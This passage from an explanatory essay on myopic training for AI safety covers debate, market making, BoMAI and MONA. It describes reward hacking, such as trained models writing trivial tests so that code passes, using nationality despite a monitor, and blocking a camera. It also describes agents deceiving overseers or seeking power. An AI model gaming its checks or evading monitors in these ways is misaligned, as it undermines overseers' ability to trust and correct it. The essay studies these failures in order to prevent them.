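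A debater has to plan its later statements, so per-step myopia would severely impair it. But it does need to be myopic per episode, because otherwise it might argue deceptively in one debate to gain an advantage in others or to secure its own deployment. Hubinger also notes that the second debater often has to defend an answer it considers second best, so any inspection that penalised all deception would also penalise playing the game properly.

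### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (2020), Hubinger's own variation on debate, replaces the two opponents with a predictor and an adversary. In the simplest version the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as "Is the tram better?", and training repeats the following steps:

1. The predictor gives the probability that the judge will say yes at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
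3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again, and the adversary replies again, until the prediction stops changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final answer.

The predictor learns to make each prediction match the judge's final answer. The adversary earns reward for how far each argument shifts the prediction. If the predictor starts at 60% for the tram, the adversary might point out that building it would close the main shopping street for three years. If the prediction falls to 35%, the adversary's best move may then be to argue for the tram. After training, the developers deploy the predictor and discard the adversary.

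The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade on whether something will happen. The predictor sets a price, and the adversary is a trader who profits by moving it. If the price holds steady, no further argument should change the judge's mind. An ideal predictor would immediately predict what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument. Hubinger thinks this prediction should be at least as well aligned as the outcome of debate, which includes only the best arguments for two positions. Neither scheme helps if the judge finds some false arguments more convincing than the true ones.

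The adversary must be myopic per step. Katja Grace had earlier proposed a similar scheme, in which you pay a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind. Christiano concluded that this wouldn't work, because the liar could collect more money by splitting the information into tiny pieces. A myopic adversary wouldn't do this, because it tries only to cause the largest immediate change in belief. Hubinger considers the requirement "more of a feature than a bug". To verify per-step myopia, an inspector only has to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all, rather than work out where the planning stops, as it would for the per-episode myopia that debate needs.

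### Shah's objections and Hubinger's replies

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made two main objections in the comments on *AI safety via market making*. The first is that market making is weaker than debate. A judge who can only add two numbers has no reason to accept the adversary's claim about half the city, so the adversary would have to go through roughly 1,000 additions, whereas debate needed to divide the city only ten times. In the complexity analogy, Shah placed market making at NP and debate at PSPACE.

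Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. For example, if the predictor gives 120,000 for the north and 80,000 for the south, the adversary could add these to get 200,000, and the judge would check only the addition. If the predictor is right about all smaller areas, one such argument can always correct a wrong total, so training should remove the error. The same reasoning applies to the halves, the quarters, and so on down to single zones.

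Shah answered that this makes the judge trust answers that the judge can't check, and that it works only if every question leads to smaller ones. Otherwise the predictor's mistakes can support each other. For example, "8 − 5 = 2" follows from "2 + 5 = 8", and vice versa. Hubinger agreed that people would have to choose questions that really are smaller, and noted that amplification has the same requirement.

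The second objection concerns what the myopic adversary would learn. Shah's example used coin flips, but zones work equally well. Suppose the tram would be faster than the bus in 700 of 1,000 zones, and the question is how many such zones there are. The judge can look at one zone at a time and counts each unseen zone as half. There is time to reveal only 20.

Suppose the adversary reveals zones at random. Each one moves the judge's estimate up or down by half a zone. A predictor that has adapted to this adversary can't know which zone comes next, so its prediction moves by about the same amount, and the adversary earns a reward every time. It would earn nothing if the predictor always predicted 700. With 20 random zones, the tram would be faster in about 14, and the judge would finish near 14 + 490 = 504. The predictor learns to give that number, which is correct as a forecast of the judge's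 final answer but far from the truth.

Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he intends. It benefits from being unpredictable only because the predictor adapted to its policy during earlier training. A properly myopic adversary would take the current prediction as given and choose whichever argument moves it most. Shah then asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger suggested starting with ordinary myopic training, but conceded that this only avoids creating an incentive against the right kind of myopia. He would add the inspections described earlier to get that myopia, though he said whether they would work was "still pretty unknown".

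I think Shah's objection is serious for any scheme that counts on myopic training to produce a myopic model.

Market making rewards the adversary one step at a time, as designed, but an adversary that has learned to be unpredictable can still earn more than one that lets the prediction settle on the truth. Shah expected debate to avoid this problem because it is a zero-sum game. He also expected imitative amplification to handle the coin example, but he proved neither claim in the exchange.

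### Newer versions of market making

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making with existing language models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The same model played both roles. The exchange ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, the Qwen models' final judgments were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first ones. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5, and two of the GPT models did worse on four of the five sets.

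These results suggest that hearing objections can help a model correct itself, although some of the gain may come from having more chances to think. They don't settle the argument between Shah and Hubinger. Gho and colleagues prompted the models to play their roles and didn't train them on the market's rewards, so no adversary could learn the strategy that worried Shah. They also assumed good faith on both sides and used only questions with two possible answers.

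Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, change the reward itself. Copies of a model take turns giving the judge information, and the judge may be making any kind of decision, not just a yes-or-no forecast. The judge waits until the end and then works out how much each contribution improved the decision:

reward for contribution n = expected value of (U(dₙ) − U(dₙ₋₁)), given everything revealed, minus the cost of contribution n

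Here dₙ is the decision the judge would have made after n contributions, and U measures how good that decision turns out to be. A copy earns reward for improving the decision, whereas Hubinger's adversary earns it for moving the prediction.

One of the paper's examples shows why the delay matters. Suppose the judge gives a 10% chance that the tram will attract more passengers than the buses. A survey raises this to 40%, but learning that it covered only streets next to the planned line lowers the figure to 20%. Each reward is the expected change in U, the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what actually happens. If the judge rewards the model immediately, it gets about 0.31 for the survey alone and about 0.04 for the survey with its caveat, so it does better by leaving the caveat out. If the judge waits, another copy can supply the caveat and get about 0.09, and the copy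 that gave only the survey ends up with about −0.05.

Unlike debate, this game isn't zero-sum, so a fixed number of copies could collude to increase their total reward. The exchange therefore has to stay open to further copies. The paper argues that when any copy can be followed by another, the first should give the most valuable information that no later copy could profitably add to, and the rest should stay silent.

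That information may still not be the best available. Suppose the tram is the better choice, but someone can object at little cost that similar lines went over budget, and only an engineering study costing 100 units could answer that objection. The first copy has no reason to recommend the tram, because a later copy would raise the objection and answering it would cost too much. The judge stays with the buses. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the resulting loss never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not yet proved this.

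## Why use a myopic reinforcement learner as a component?

Most of the schemes above work as intended only if X disregards what happens after its current answer or debate. This requirement is odd, since people hope to use these systems for long projects. The argument for it is that the overseer can supply the foresight instead, and people have more reason to trust a forecast they understand than a strategy a model found by trial and error.

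### How far ahead training looks

The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards influence how training adjusts the current action. Per-step myopic training (γ = 0) counts only the current action's reward, while per-episode myopic training counts rewards until the current task ends.

These definitions describe the training rule. The rule alone doesn't show whether the trained model also stops planning at that point.

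Short horizons are already common. In a 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, said that developers who train chatbots on human ratings typically optimise a single response at a time. Myopic training matters more for agents that work on their own for long stretches. Lindner suggested that a developer might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result.

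### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops a version of per-episode myopia in detail. Its agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

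A sufficiently capable reward maximiser would ordinarily have a reason to seize power, because it could then control its own reward indefinitely. BoMAI chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then that episode's rewards are fixed, so it would gain no reward by recruiting the operator into an outside scheme, even if it saw a way to do so.

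This argument assumes that the agent has true beliefs about where its reward comes from. BoMAI has to learn this from experience. It could conclude that its reward is whatever the operator enters, or that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which somebody could alter after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the agent's experience equally well, but the second gives the agent a reason to trick the operator into tampering.

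Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a theory's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. A theory that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. If that is true of every sufficiently accurate theory, then as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless theories approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who takes over in some of the early episodes.

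Both results concern the long run. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes only informal claims about the agent's earlier behavior. Nobody could build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

Per-episode myopia also leaves BoMAI free to plan within the episode. It has an incentive to give convincing answers, which need to be correct only where the operator could detect an error, and it could spend a long conversation preparing the operator to accept a bad answer. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because operators can find the fault later and try again. That is less reassuring if the operators can't find the fault. A one-step horizon would remove the incentive for this preparation, but also the incentive for honest planning.

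### Immediate reward plus approval

MONA brings the planning back through the reward. In a state s, each kind of training looks for the action a with the highest score:

ordinary: r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards, discounted by γ

myopic: r(s, a)

MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward. The overseer gives approval, as before, without seeing what the action led to.

For example, suppose an agent handles customer service for an online shop for two weeks, and its reward depends on customer reviews. In the first week it can answer messages, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to another 1 in the second week. Or it can ignore the messages and open dozens of test accounts, which earns nothing until the second week, when the agent uses them to post glowing reviews and earns 5. The overseer doesn't suspect fake reviews, sees no use for the accounts, and expects the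 unanswered messages to ruin the second week. They therefore forecast a second-week reward of 0 if the agent opens the accounts and 1 if it answers messages.

| First-week action | Reward now | Reward later | Overseer's forecast | Ordinary score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden set-up | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Ordinary training prefers the set-up to plain work, by 5 to 2, while MONA prefers plain work, by 2 to 0. MONA gave this result without the overseer having to detect the fraud, because the overseer saw no value in the set-up.

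Purely myopic training would also pick plain work here, which scores 1 against 0 for the alternative. If the agent could instead spend the first week studying the products, it would earn 0 now and 3 later. MONA would favour studying if the forecast were accurate, but purely myopic training would not.

If the overseer waits for the second week and uses the observed reward as approval, the set-up scores 0 + 5 and the hack returns. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. At the least safe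 end, the overseer lets the agent finish the task and passes the final reward back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Even partial dependence on outcomes can cause problems. In one experiment, a frozen model finished the task and the trained agent received the result as approval. The agent learned to pass forbidden information to the frozen model.

An overseer who forecasts the reward accurately can also reintroduce the hack. Suppose the shop's overseer consults a prediction market, and some traders guess that the accounts will produce good reviews. The market price implies a forecast of 5, so MONA now trains the agent to commit fraud. In the interview, Filan argued that MONA is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee the high reward, or if they foresee it and recognise that the agent would get it by bad means. He said it fails if they foresee the reward but not the means. Lindner agreed,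 but couldn't think of many plausible ways this could happen apart from cases like prediction markets.

Filan suggested one case, in which an agent hands part of its task to another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer can see that the optimiser will probably meet its target, but not how. Someone who hires a contractor based on price and deadline is in roughly this position. This seems like a serious gap, because delegation is an ordinary part of large projects.

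MONA can reject useful plans. Suppose, in the same example, that the agent would use the accounts honestly, to test the checkout page as customers see it, and would find the fault behind most of the complaints. The set-up now deserves its value of 5, but the overseer still sees no point in it and forecasts 0. MONA therefore picks plain work and gives up 3 points. It would choose the set-up only if the overseer's forecast for it exceeded 2.

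### What the theorems guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument in terms of *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable directly. In a causal diagram, this means a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the variable, to something the agent is scored on.

Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. The first-week action affects the second week's reviews, which count towards that action's score. Under MONA, the agent has a control incentive only on the immediate state and on the reward and approval for its current action. Opening accounts may still lead to fake reviews, but those reviews no longer count towards the score for opening accounts.

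The theorem depends on approval having no arrow from later events. If the overseer computes approval from the second week's reviews, the path from action to reviews to score returns, along with the incentive. The theorem also does not remove the incentive to influence approval itself, for instance by describing the accounts in a way that makes them look useful.

Cohen and colleagues' work on BoMAI gives another reason for caution. A diagram with all the right properties doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent may have formed different beliefs about what its reward depends on. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit. It describes what the score rewards, which is good evidence about what training will reinforce but not a proof about the trained model.

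Their other theorems concern capability. If approval equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA learns an optimal policy even though it optimises only one step at a time. This is because the best action in any state maximises the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and ideal approval supplies the second term exactly.

But "optimal" here means optimal for the reward as written. In the shop, the best possible policy earns 5 by posting fake reviews, so ideal approval for the set-up is 5 and MONA learns the hack. Filan made the same point in the interview, saying that MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning if approval is the true value of each action under the actual reward function. The theorem shows that MONA can be competitive, but it relies on a form of approval that would remove the protection whenever the reward is wrong.

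A third theorem is more useful because it doesn't need a perfect overseer. If approval is the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the action, then the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every starting state, while an imitator would only match the expert. This holds whether the expert's policy is good or bad.

The forecasts in the shop example fit this description. An honest expert who takes over after a week of plain work earns 1. An honest expert who takes over after the set-up earns 0, because they have a backlog of messages and don't intend to post fake reviews. Suppose this expert habitually spends the first week writing reports, which earns 0 now and 1 later. An imitator would write reports too. The MONA agent compares 0 + 1 for reports with 1 + 1 for plain work, so it chooses plain work and answers messages. It does better than the expert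 by looking one step ahead and relying on the expert's forecasts for later rewards.

This guarantee is about measured reward, so it doesn't rule out bad behaviour. If the test accounts happen to exist already when the second week begins, the MONA agent will post fake reviews, because that takes only one step and earns 5 immediately.

A longer horizon does not always bring in more reward, so developers cannot always trade capability against safety by adjusting that one number. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with three steps and one real choice, between an upper path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a lower path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. A learner that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1, takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, the maximum. A learner that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and earns −91, because the third reward outweighs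 the first two.

The one-step learner is lucky, but a short-sighted learner could stumble into a long hack in the same way if the preparation happened to earn a high immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that a given horizon excludes all hacks longer than that horizon. They argue that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than optimising for one, since long plans that look good and turn out badly are hard to find by chance. That seems reasonable for a single agent on an unfamiliar task, but the argument would be weaker if the agent already knew many such plans from earlier training.

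### Approval from an amplified overseer

The theorem about experts suggests that MONA and amplification could work together if the amplified system, H with several copies of X, serves as the expert. The argument below is derived from the theorem, but Farquhar and colleagues do not make it.

Start with a model X₀. For each action that the next model might take, approval is the return that Amplify^H(X₀) could expect by taking over afterwards. By the theorem, a new model X₁ that maximises reward plus this approval does at least as well as Amplify^H(X₀). If adding H and more copies never makes a model worse, then Amplify^H(X₁) does at least as well as X₁, and the next round can begin. Writing V for the expected return from any given state,

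V(Amplify^H(X₀)) ≤ V(X₁) ≤ V(Amplify^H(X₁)) ≤ V(X₂) ≤ …

Each round is then a step of *policy improvement*, the standard procedure in which a learner evaluates its current policy and switches to actions that look better one step ahead. If X₁ is trained by imitation, it can at best equal the amplified system it learned from, but training on approval can make it better than that system because choosing the best available action adds one step of search.

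The chain holds only if the forecasts are exact, X finds the highest-scoring action in every state, and the reward means the same thing in every round. If each forecast can be wrong by up to δ, the new model may choose an action that is worse than the expert's by up to 2δ, and over n steps it may fall short by up to 2δn. In a ten-step task with errors of 0.1, that is a loss of up to 2 points. For a transit plan, nobody can measure the return, so "at least as well" can only mean by H's standards.

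A less obvious problem is that repeated policy improvement can find the policy with the highest measured reward even if that policy relies on a hack. After one round in the shop example, X₁ does plain work in the first week. But it would post fake reviews in the second week if the test accounts were available, because this pays 5 at once. If H relies on copies of X₁ and follows their suggestions, the amplified system would earn 5 by taking over once the accounts are open. An accurate forecast for opening the accounts therefore rises from 0 to 5, and X₂ learns the two-step hack that X₁ avoided.

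Each round can thus extend a hack backwards by a step, even though every model in the series has a one-step horizon. H prevents this by refusing to give credit for rewards obtained by means H would reject. So approval should be a forecast of what H would endorse, not of what the amplified system would score. The guarantee then applies to the endorsed return, and it's only as good as H's ability to see how the copies would get their results.

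Research on *amplified oversight*, another name for scalable oversight, is supposed to provide that ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) starts from an ideal in which overseers know everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs, and always endorse those outputs correctly. Amplified oversight aims for a smaller version of this ideal, covering one input and output at a time. The main idea is to use the AI itself to make its reasons clear to the overseer. Without such help, for example, even expert lawyers would take a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages against their clients' intentions.

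The overseer of a myopic learner only has to judge one output at a time, because the reward for each action depends on the overseer's evaluation of that action alone. If training instead added up rewards over a hundred actions, an overseer who could explain each action separately might still miss what they achieved together.

Better oversight could also make larger steps acceptable. In the interview, Lindner advised choosing the largest step in which the model couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible. He often imagines an amplified overseer supplying the feedback. Developers would then have to test how well that overseer judges steps of different lengths.

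An amplified overseer could also recover some of the good plans that an unaided one would miss. Farquhar and colleagues use AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of what MONA would give up, but Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't sure the example was a good one. He recalled that Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, even though they wouldn't have played it. Filan thought some openings discovered by Go programs were better examples, because they look bad until you play them forward about ten moves. H could explore those ten moves with copies of X before giving approval.

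He proposed an experiment in which researchers would train a Go program with approval from a strong amateur's value function and measure how far the program surpassed the amateur. The theorem guarantees only that the program would do no worse than the amateur.

### A far-sighted imitator

Amplification needs myopia even when reward hacking is not a concern. In the extreme case of the problem Hubinger described, a far-sighted X gives H a blank subanswer to make H easier to predict.

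Suppose X can give a useful subanswer that exactly matches its training target. H then writes a detailed final answer, which X predicts with an error of 4. If X returns a blank instead, its error on the subquestion is 2, but H gives up and writes "don't know", which X predicts perfectly. A model that minimises total error returns the blank, because the total is 2 rather than 4. A myopic model minimises only the error on the current question, so it gives the useful subanswer, where the error is 0 rather than 2.

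A far-sighted X would learn to make the whole group worse at its job, so myopia keeps this system capable, even though it makes systems less capable in most settings. Approval has the same weakness if training adds up ratings over many questions, because X could give H subanswers that make H rate more generously later.

### Why approval should not add up over time

Lengthening the horizon even a little, by training X to maximise the sum of its approvals over a whole task, would be a mistake, because each approval already accounts for the action's future consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when a reward function mixes the reward for being in a state with the value of what the state leads to.

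Their example has three states, and the delivery robot can serve as the agent. The robot waits an average of 98 steps for an order and gets no reward. It then spends one step at the customer's door, where it gets a reward of −1 for blocking the corridor, and one step handing over the parcel, where it gets a reward of 100. Ignoring travel time, each delivery takes 100 steps and has a total reward of 99, an average of 0.99 per step.

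Now suppose the overseer wants to encourage the robot and gives it 5 for each step it spends at the door, because that is a sensible place to take a parcel. If the robot delivers, it earns 105 every 100 steps, or 1.05 per step. If it stays at the door forever, it earns 5 per step. A learner that maximises its long-run average therefore stays at the door and never delivers the parcel, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

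Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into reward produces this result if the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough. The proof covers only the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't return often to high-reward states but can easily stay in a state that is valuable only for what comes next.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers trained on a reward model learned from people. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward.

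A reward model built from human preferences may contain a good deal of approval even if the overseer didn't put it there deliberately. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that leaves the agent better placed. Common methods for learning rewards assume instead that people only add up what the agent earned in each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single moves by how well placed they leave the agent, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant.

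A one-step learner can use the same forecasts safely. At the door, it compares handing over the parcel with waiting one more step. Waiting lowers the score by 1 for blocking the corridor and by another 0.99 for delaying all future income by a step. With accurate forecasts, handing over therefore scores 1.99 higher, and the robot delivers. Both scores count the coming delivery once, whereas a learner that sums approval over time counts it again for every step it postpones the delivery.

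Summing rewards can work if each reward measures only the change in prospects, since an agent then gets nothing for standing still. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the optimal policy stays the same when the reward is an exact measure of how each action compares with the best one. But in the experiments from that earlier work, agents did badly when the learned measure was approximate, and an overseer's forecasts will always be approximate.

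This matters for *process supervision*, in which a model gets feedback on each step of its work. Lindner said that the term often used to mean something like MONA, but that people training reasoning models now usually use it to mean rewarding each step while still optimising for the sum of the rewards. If those step rewards are based on how promising a step looks, they carry the risk that Marklund and colleagues describe.

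Longer horizons are possible without double counting. Farquhar and colleagues' multi-step version adds up only the environment's rewards over those steps, then adds approval once, for whatever comes afterwards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small independent study of learned approval, instead writes the objective as a discounted sum of approval over h steps. The two versions agree for h = 1 if Heath's approval includes the immediate reward. For longer horizons, Heath's formula adds forecasts that may overlap, so it avoids double counting only if each approval leaves out whatever the next one will count.

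## Does myopic training stop reward hacking in experiments, and what does it cost?

MONA's theorems describe what a score rewards, so experiments are needed to find out what a trained model does. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments where they expected ordinary training to find a multi-step hack. Ordinary training found the hack in all three, while MONA avoided it. MONA's drawbacks are harder to judge because each environment had a reward that was wrong in a way the researchers knew about, and a method that ignores later rewards will look good when those rewards are misleading.

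### Two separate choices about feedback

*Outcome-based* reward scores the result of a task, such as whether a finished program works. *Process-based* reward scores the steps along the way, such as whether the plan for the program makes sense. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post about the MONA paper, Shah, one of its authors, separated the choice between these two kinds of reward from the choice of whether training passes rewards backwards in time, so that an early step gets credit for a later reward. Describing MONA only as process-based reward leaves out the second choice.

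| | Later rewards count towards earlier steps | Each step counts only its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for steps | Ordinary training with step-level feedback | MONA |
| Rewards for outcomes | Common training for long agent tasks | Myopic training that uses the outcome as approval |

In the main experiments, both learners received the same rewards for the same steps. The researchers changed only whether later rewards counted, so any difference in behaviour comes from that change. The ordinary learner still hacked the reward, which shows that feedback on each step is not enough by itself to prevent hacking.

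### Writing tests and then code

In the first environment, the task described earlier, a model writes ten tests for each problem and then the code. Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, on 649 problems. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests between 0 and 1 for being valid and correct. The code earned a score between 0 and 1 for the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score, so an ordinary learner had much more to gain from easy tests than from good ones.

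Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They suspect this affected its learning in subtle ways. Without that prompt, ordinary training still produced the hack, while MONA avoided it but didn't teach the model anything new.

The researchers trained each learner ten times with different random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, its test used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner's code sorted the list. The ordinary learner ended with the higher measured reward, but it did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back, where the MONA learner did much better.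 Both learners tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

Filan pointed out a weakness in this result when he interviewed Lindner. A trivial test can be as correct as a thorough one, so rewarding only correctness gives a learner no incentive to write thorough tests. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably gave slightly higher scores to varied tests, even though its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team had not tried a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thought the slight bias was realistic, because a person who couldn't say exactly what makes a good set of tests would still find ten copies of one test odd.

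So MONA needs the overseer to prefer honest work to preparation for a hack, though a slight preference may be enough. If the overseer scores the two equally, the result depends on what the model tended to do before training.

The single-step hack of returning memorised answers sometimes appeared under both kinds of training, though Lindner said it was more common under ordinary training. With the length penalty, the hack no longer increased the reward, because such code is long. This easy fix gives some support to the claim that single-step hacks are easier to deal with than multi-step ones.

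### Deciding on loans

In the second environment, the same model decided on invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary of each application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then saw only its summary and accepted or rejected the application.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that using nationality would help predict the labels. They first labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" otherwise. Then they reversed a random 30% of the labels and assigned nationalities to match the final labels. The income rule therefore agreed with the final label 70% of the time, and nationality 100% of the time.

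A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one earned −1. A model that used cash flow and ignored nationality could average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

while one that used nationality could average 1. Over five runs, the MONA learner came close to 0.4 and the ordinary learner went well above it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary learner's score dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality despite the monitor, while the MONA learner's score hardly changed.

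The monitor contributed very little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary learner behaved much the same. MONA therefore probably succeeded because of the limited credit rather than the monitor.

Filan wondered why the MONA learner did so well, since nothing rewarded it for including useful information in the summary. Lindner pointed out that the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the model could repeat everything that seemed relevant. He agreed that long applications and short summaries would probably have hurt its performance, unless the overseer also approved of relevant content. He also thought stronger training might have made even the MONA learner accidentally depend somewhat on nationality.

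### Blocking the camera

Long tasks were hard to study with language models, so the third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid of 16 squares. An agent has up to 50 moves to push a box into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for every move. The grid has two boxes, but the designers want the agent to push in only one. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and earn nearly twice as much.

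Here, the researchers based approval for each move on how much reward a policy that behaves as intended would earn if it took over after that move. This policy would push in only one box even if the camera were blocked, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

They then varied the optimisation horizon from 1 step (MONA) to 50. With a horizon of 1, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon increased, it began to hack from starting positions where the extra reward was only a few moves away, and with a long enough horizon it hacked from every starting position.

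The researchers added random noise to the approval to imitate a less competent overseer. A short-sighted agent failed at the task more often as the noise increased, but a somewhat longer horizon made up for this because the agent could work out more of the solution by itself. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly five to 15 steps could still work with noisy approval, and that noise did much less damage than he had expected.

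But Filan pointed out that people's mistakes are systematic rather than random. Random errors will rarely favour every move a particular hack needs, whereas an overseer with a consistent bias might. Lindner agreed that systematic errors could be a bigger problem, though he hoped people would correct them once somebody pointed them out.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval. In this environment, then, safety came mostly from the short horizon, while approval mostly made the agent competent at the task.

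Farquhar and colleagues also made the hack harder by using four partly transparent boxes, so that blocking the camera took one, two or three of them. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning the hack. A developer who knew that every available hack was complicated could use a longer horizon, but developers usually won't know this.

A final set of runs replaced the exact calculations with a neural network trained with PPO, a popular algorithm. Averaged over ten runs, MONA again learned the intended behaviour and ordinary training learned the hack. The researchers then started MONA from a network that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This check is valuable because a method might avoid hacks simply by never trying them.

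### When approval comes from what happens

Judging a summary before anyone has used it is difficult, so it may seem better to score it by how well someone does with it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment by having a frozen model, one that no longer learned, make the decision from the agent's summary. The agent received the result as approval for the summary. Training remained myopic, and the agent could no longer coordinate with its future self because a different model made the decision.

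The hack came back, and changing the nationality on an application again changed the decisions. Suppose the frozen model is right 70% of the time when it reads a neutral summary, so that such a summary earns a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If another summary conveys enough about nationality to raise that to 85%, it earns 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. One-step training will reinforce the second summary more strongly, because the benefit of the hack is now part of the immediate reward.

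The paper's most important result for anyone designing such a system is that a one-step horizon offers little protection if the outcome still affects the reward in some other way. Automatic methods often estimate a step's value from later outcomes because this is much cheaper than asking people. Farquhar and colleagues rule out several of these methods for MONA.

The experiment also raised doubts about whether the original loan hack needed two steps. If a summary could influence a model that had never trained on the task, the first step might have been enough. To check, the researchers gave the ordinary learner's summaries to a frozen model and compared its decisions with the learner's own. Early in training, the learner did only a little better than the frozen model, so it was mostly using a trick that worked on any reader. The learner's advantage then grew, which suggests that it was learning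 to write summaries that only it could fully use. The hack therefore seems to have begun as single-step and become multi-step later.

### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The example of the shop agent, with its test accounts and fake reviews, shows how they differ.

1. **The overseer predicts how they would finish the job themselves.** They approve an action if it would help them do so. The accounts are no use to someone who plans to answer messages, so they earn nothing.
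2. **The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.** They do this without seeing what the agent does next. The agent can then use its own speed or skill, as long as the overseer can see why the action helps. The main experiments with language models used this approach.
3. **The overseer asks a more powerful predictor.** This might be a research team or a prediction market. It makes more plans available, but the overseer now has to trust the predictor, which is how the prediction market let the hack back in.
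4. **The overseer finishes the job and uses the reward they get.** They can do this in a realistic simulator or in the real shop. An honest overseer would normally leave the accounts unused. But if the agent leaves instructions for "customer outreach" from those accounts, an overseer who follows them without thinking will complete the hack.
5. **The agent finishes the job in a simulator.** The overseer bases approval on the result. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are about the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it has no review page, for example, the agent can't learn this particular hack from it.
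6. **The agent finishes the job in the real shop.** The overseer passes the final reward back to the first week. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

Using a frozen model in the loan experiment corresponds to the fourth method, with the model standing in for the overseer. The approval in Camera Dropbox also came from calculating what another policy would earn by taking over, but the method was safe there. The difference seems to be that the policy in Camera Dropbox pushed in one box regardless of what the agent did, while the loan agent's summaries could influence the frozen model. A developer considering this method would therefore want to know how easily the agent can manipulate whoever takes over.

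The order of the list is based on argument, and experiments cover only a few of the methods. Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to find out which method best balances safety and capability in a realistic task.

### An auction with no hack to prevent

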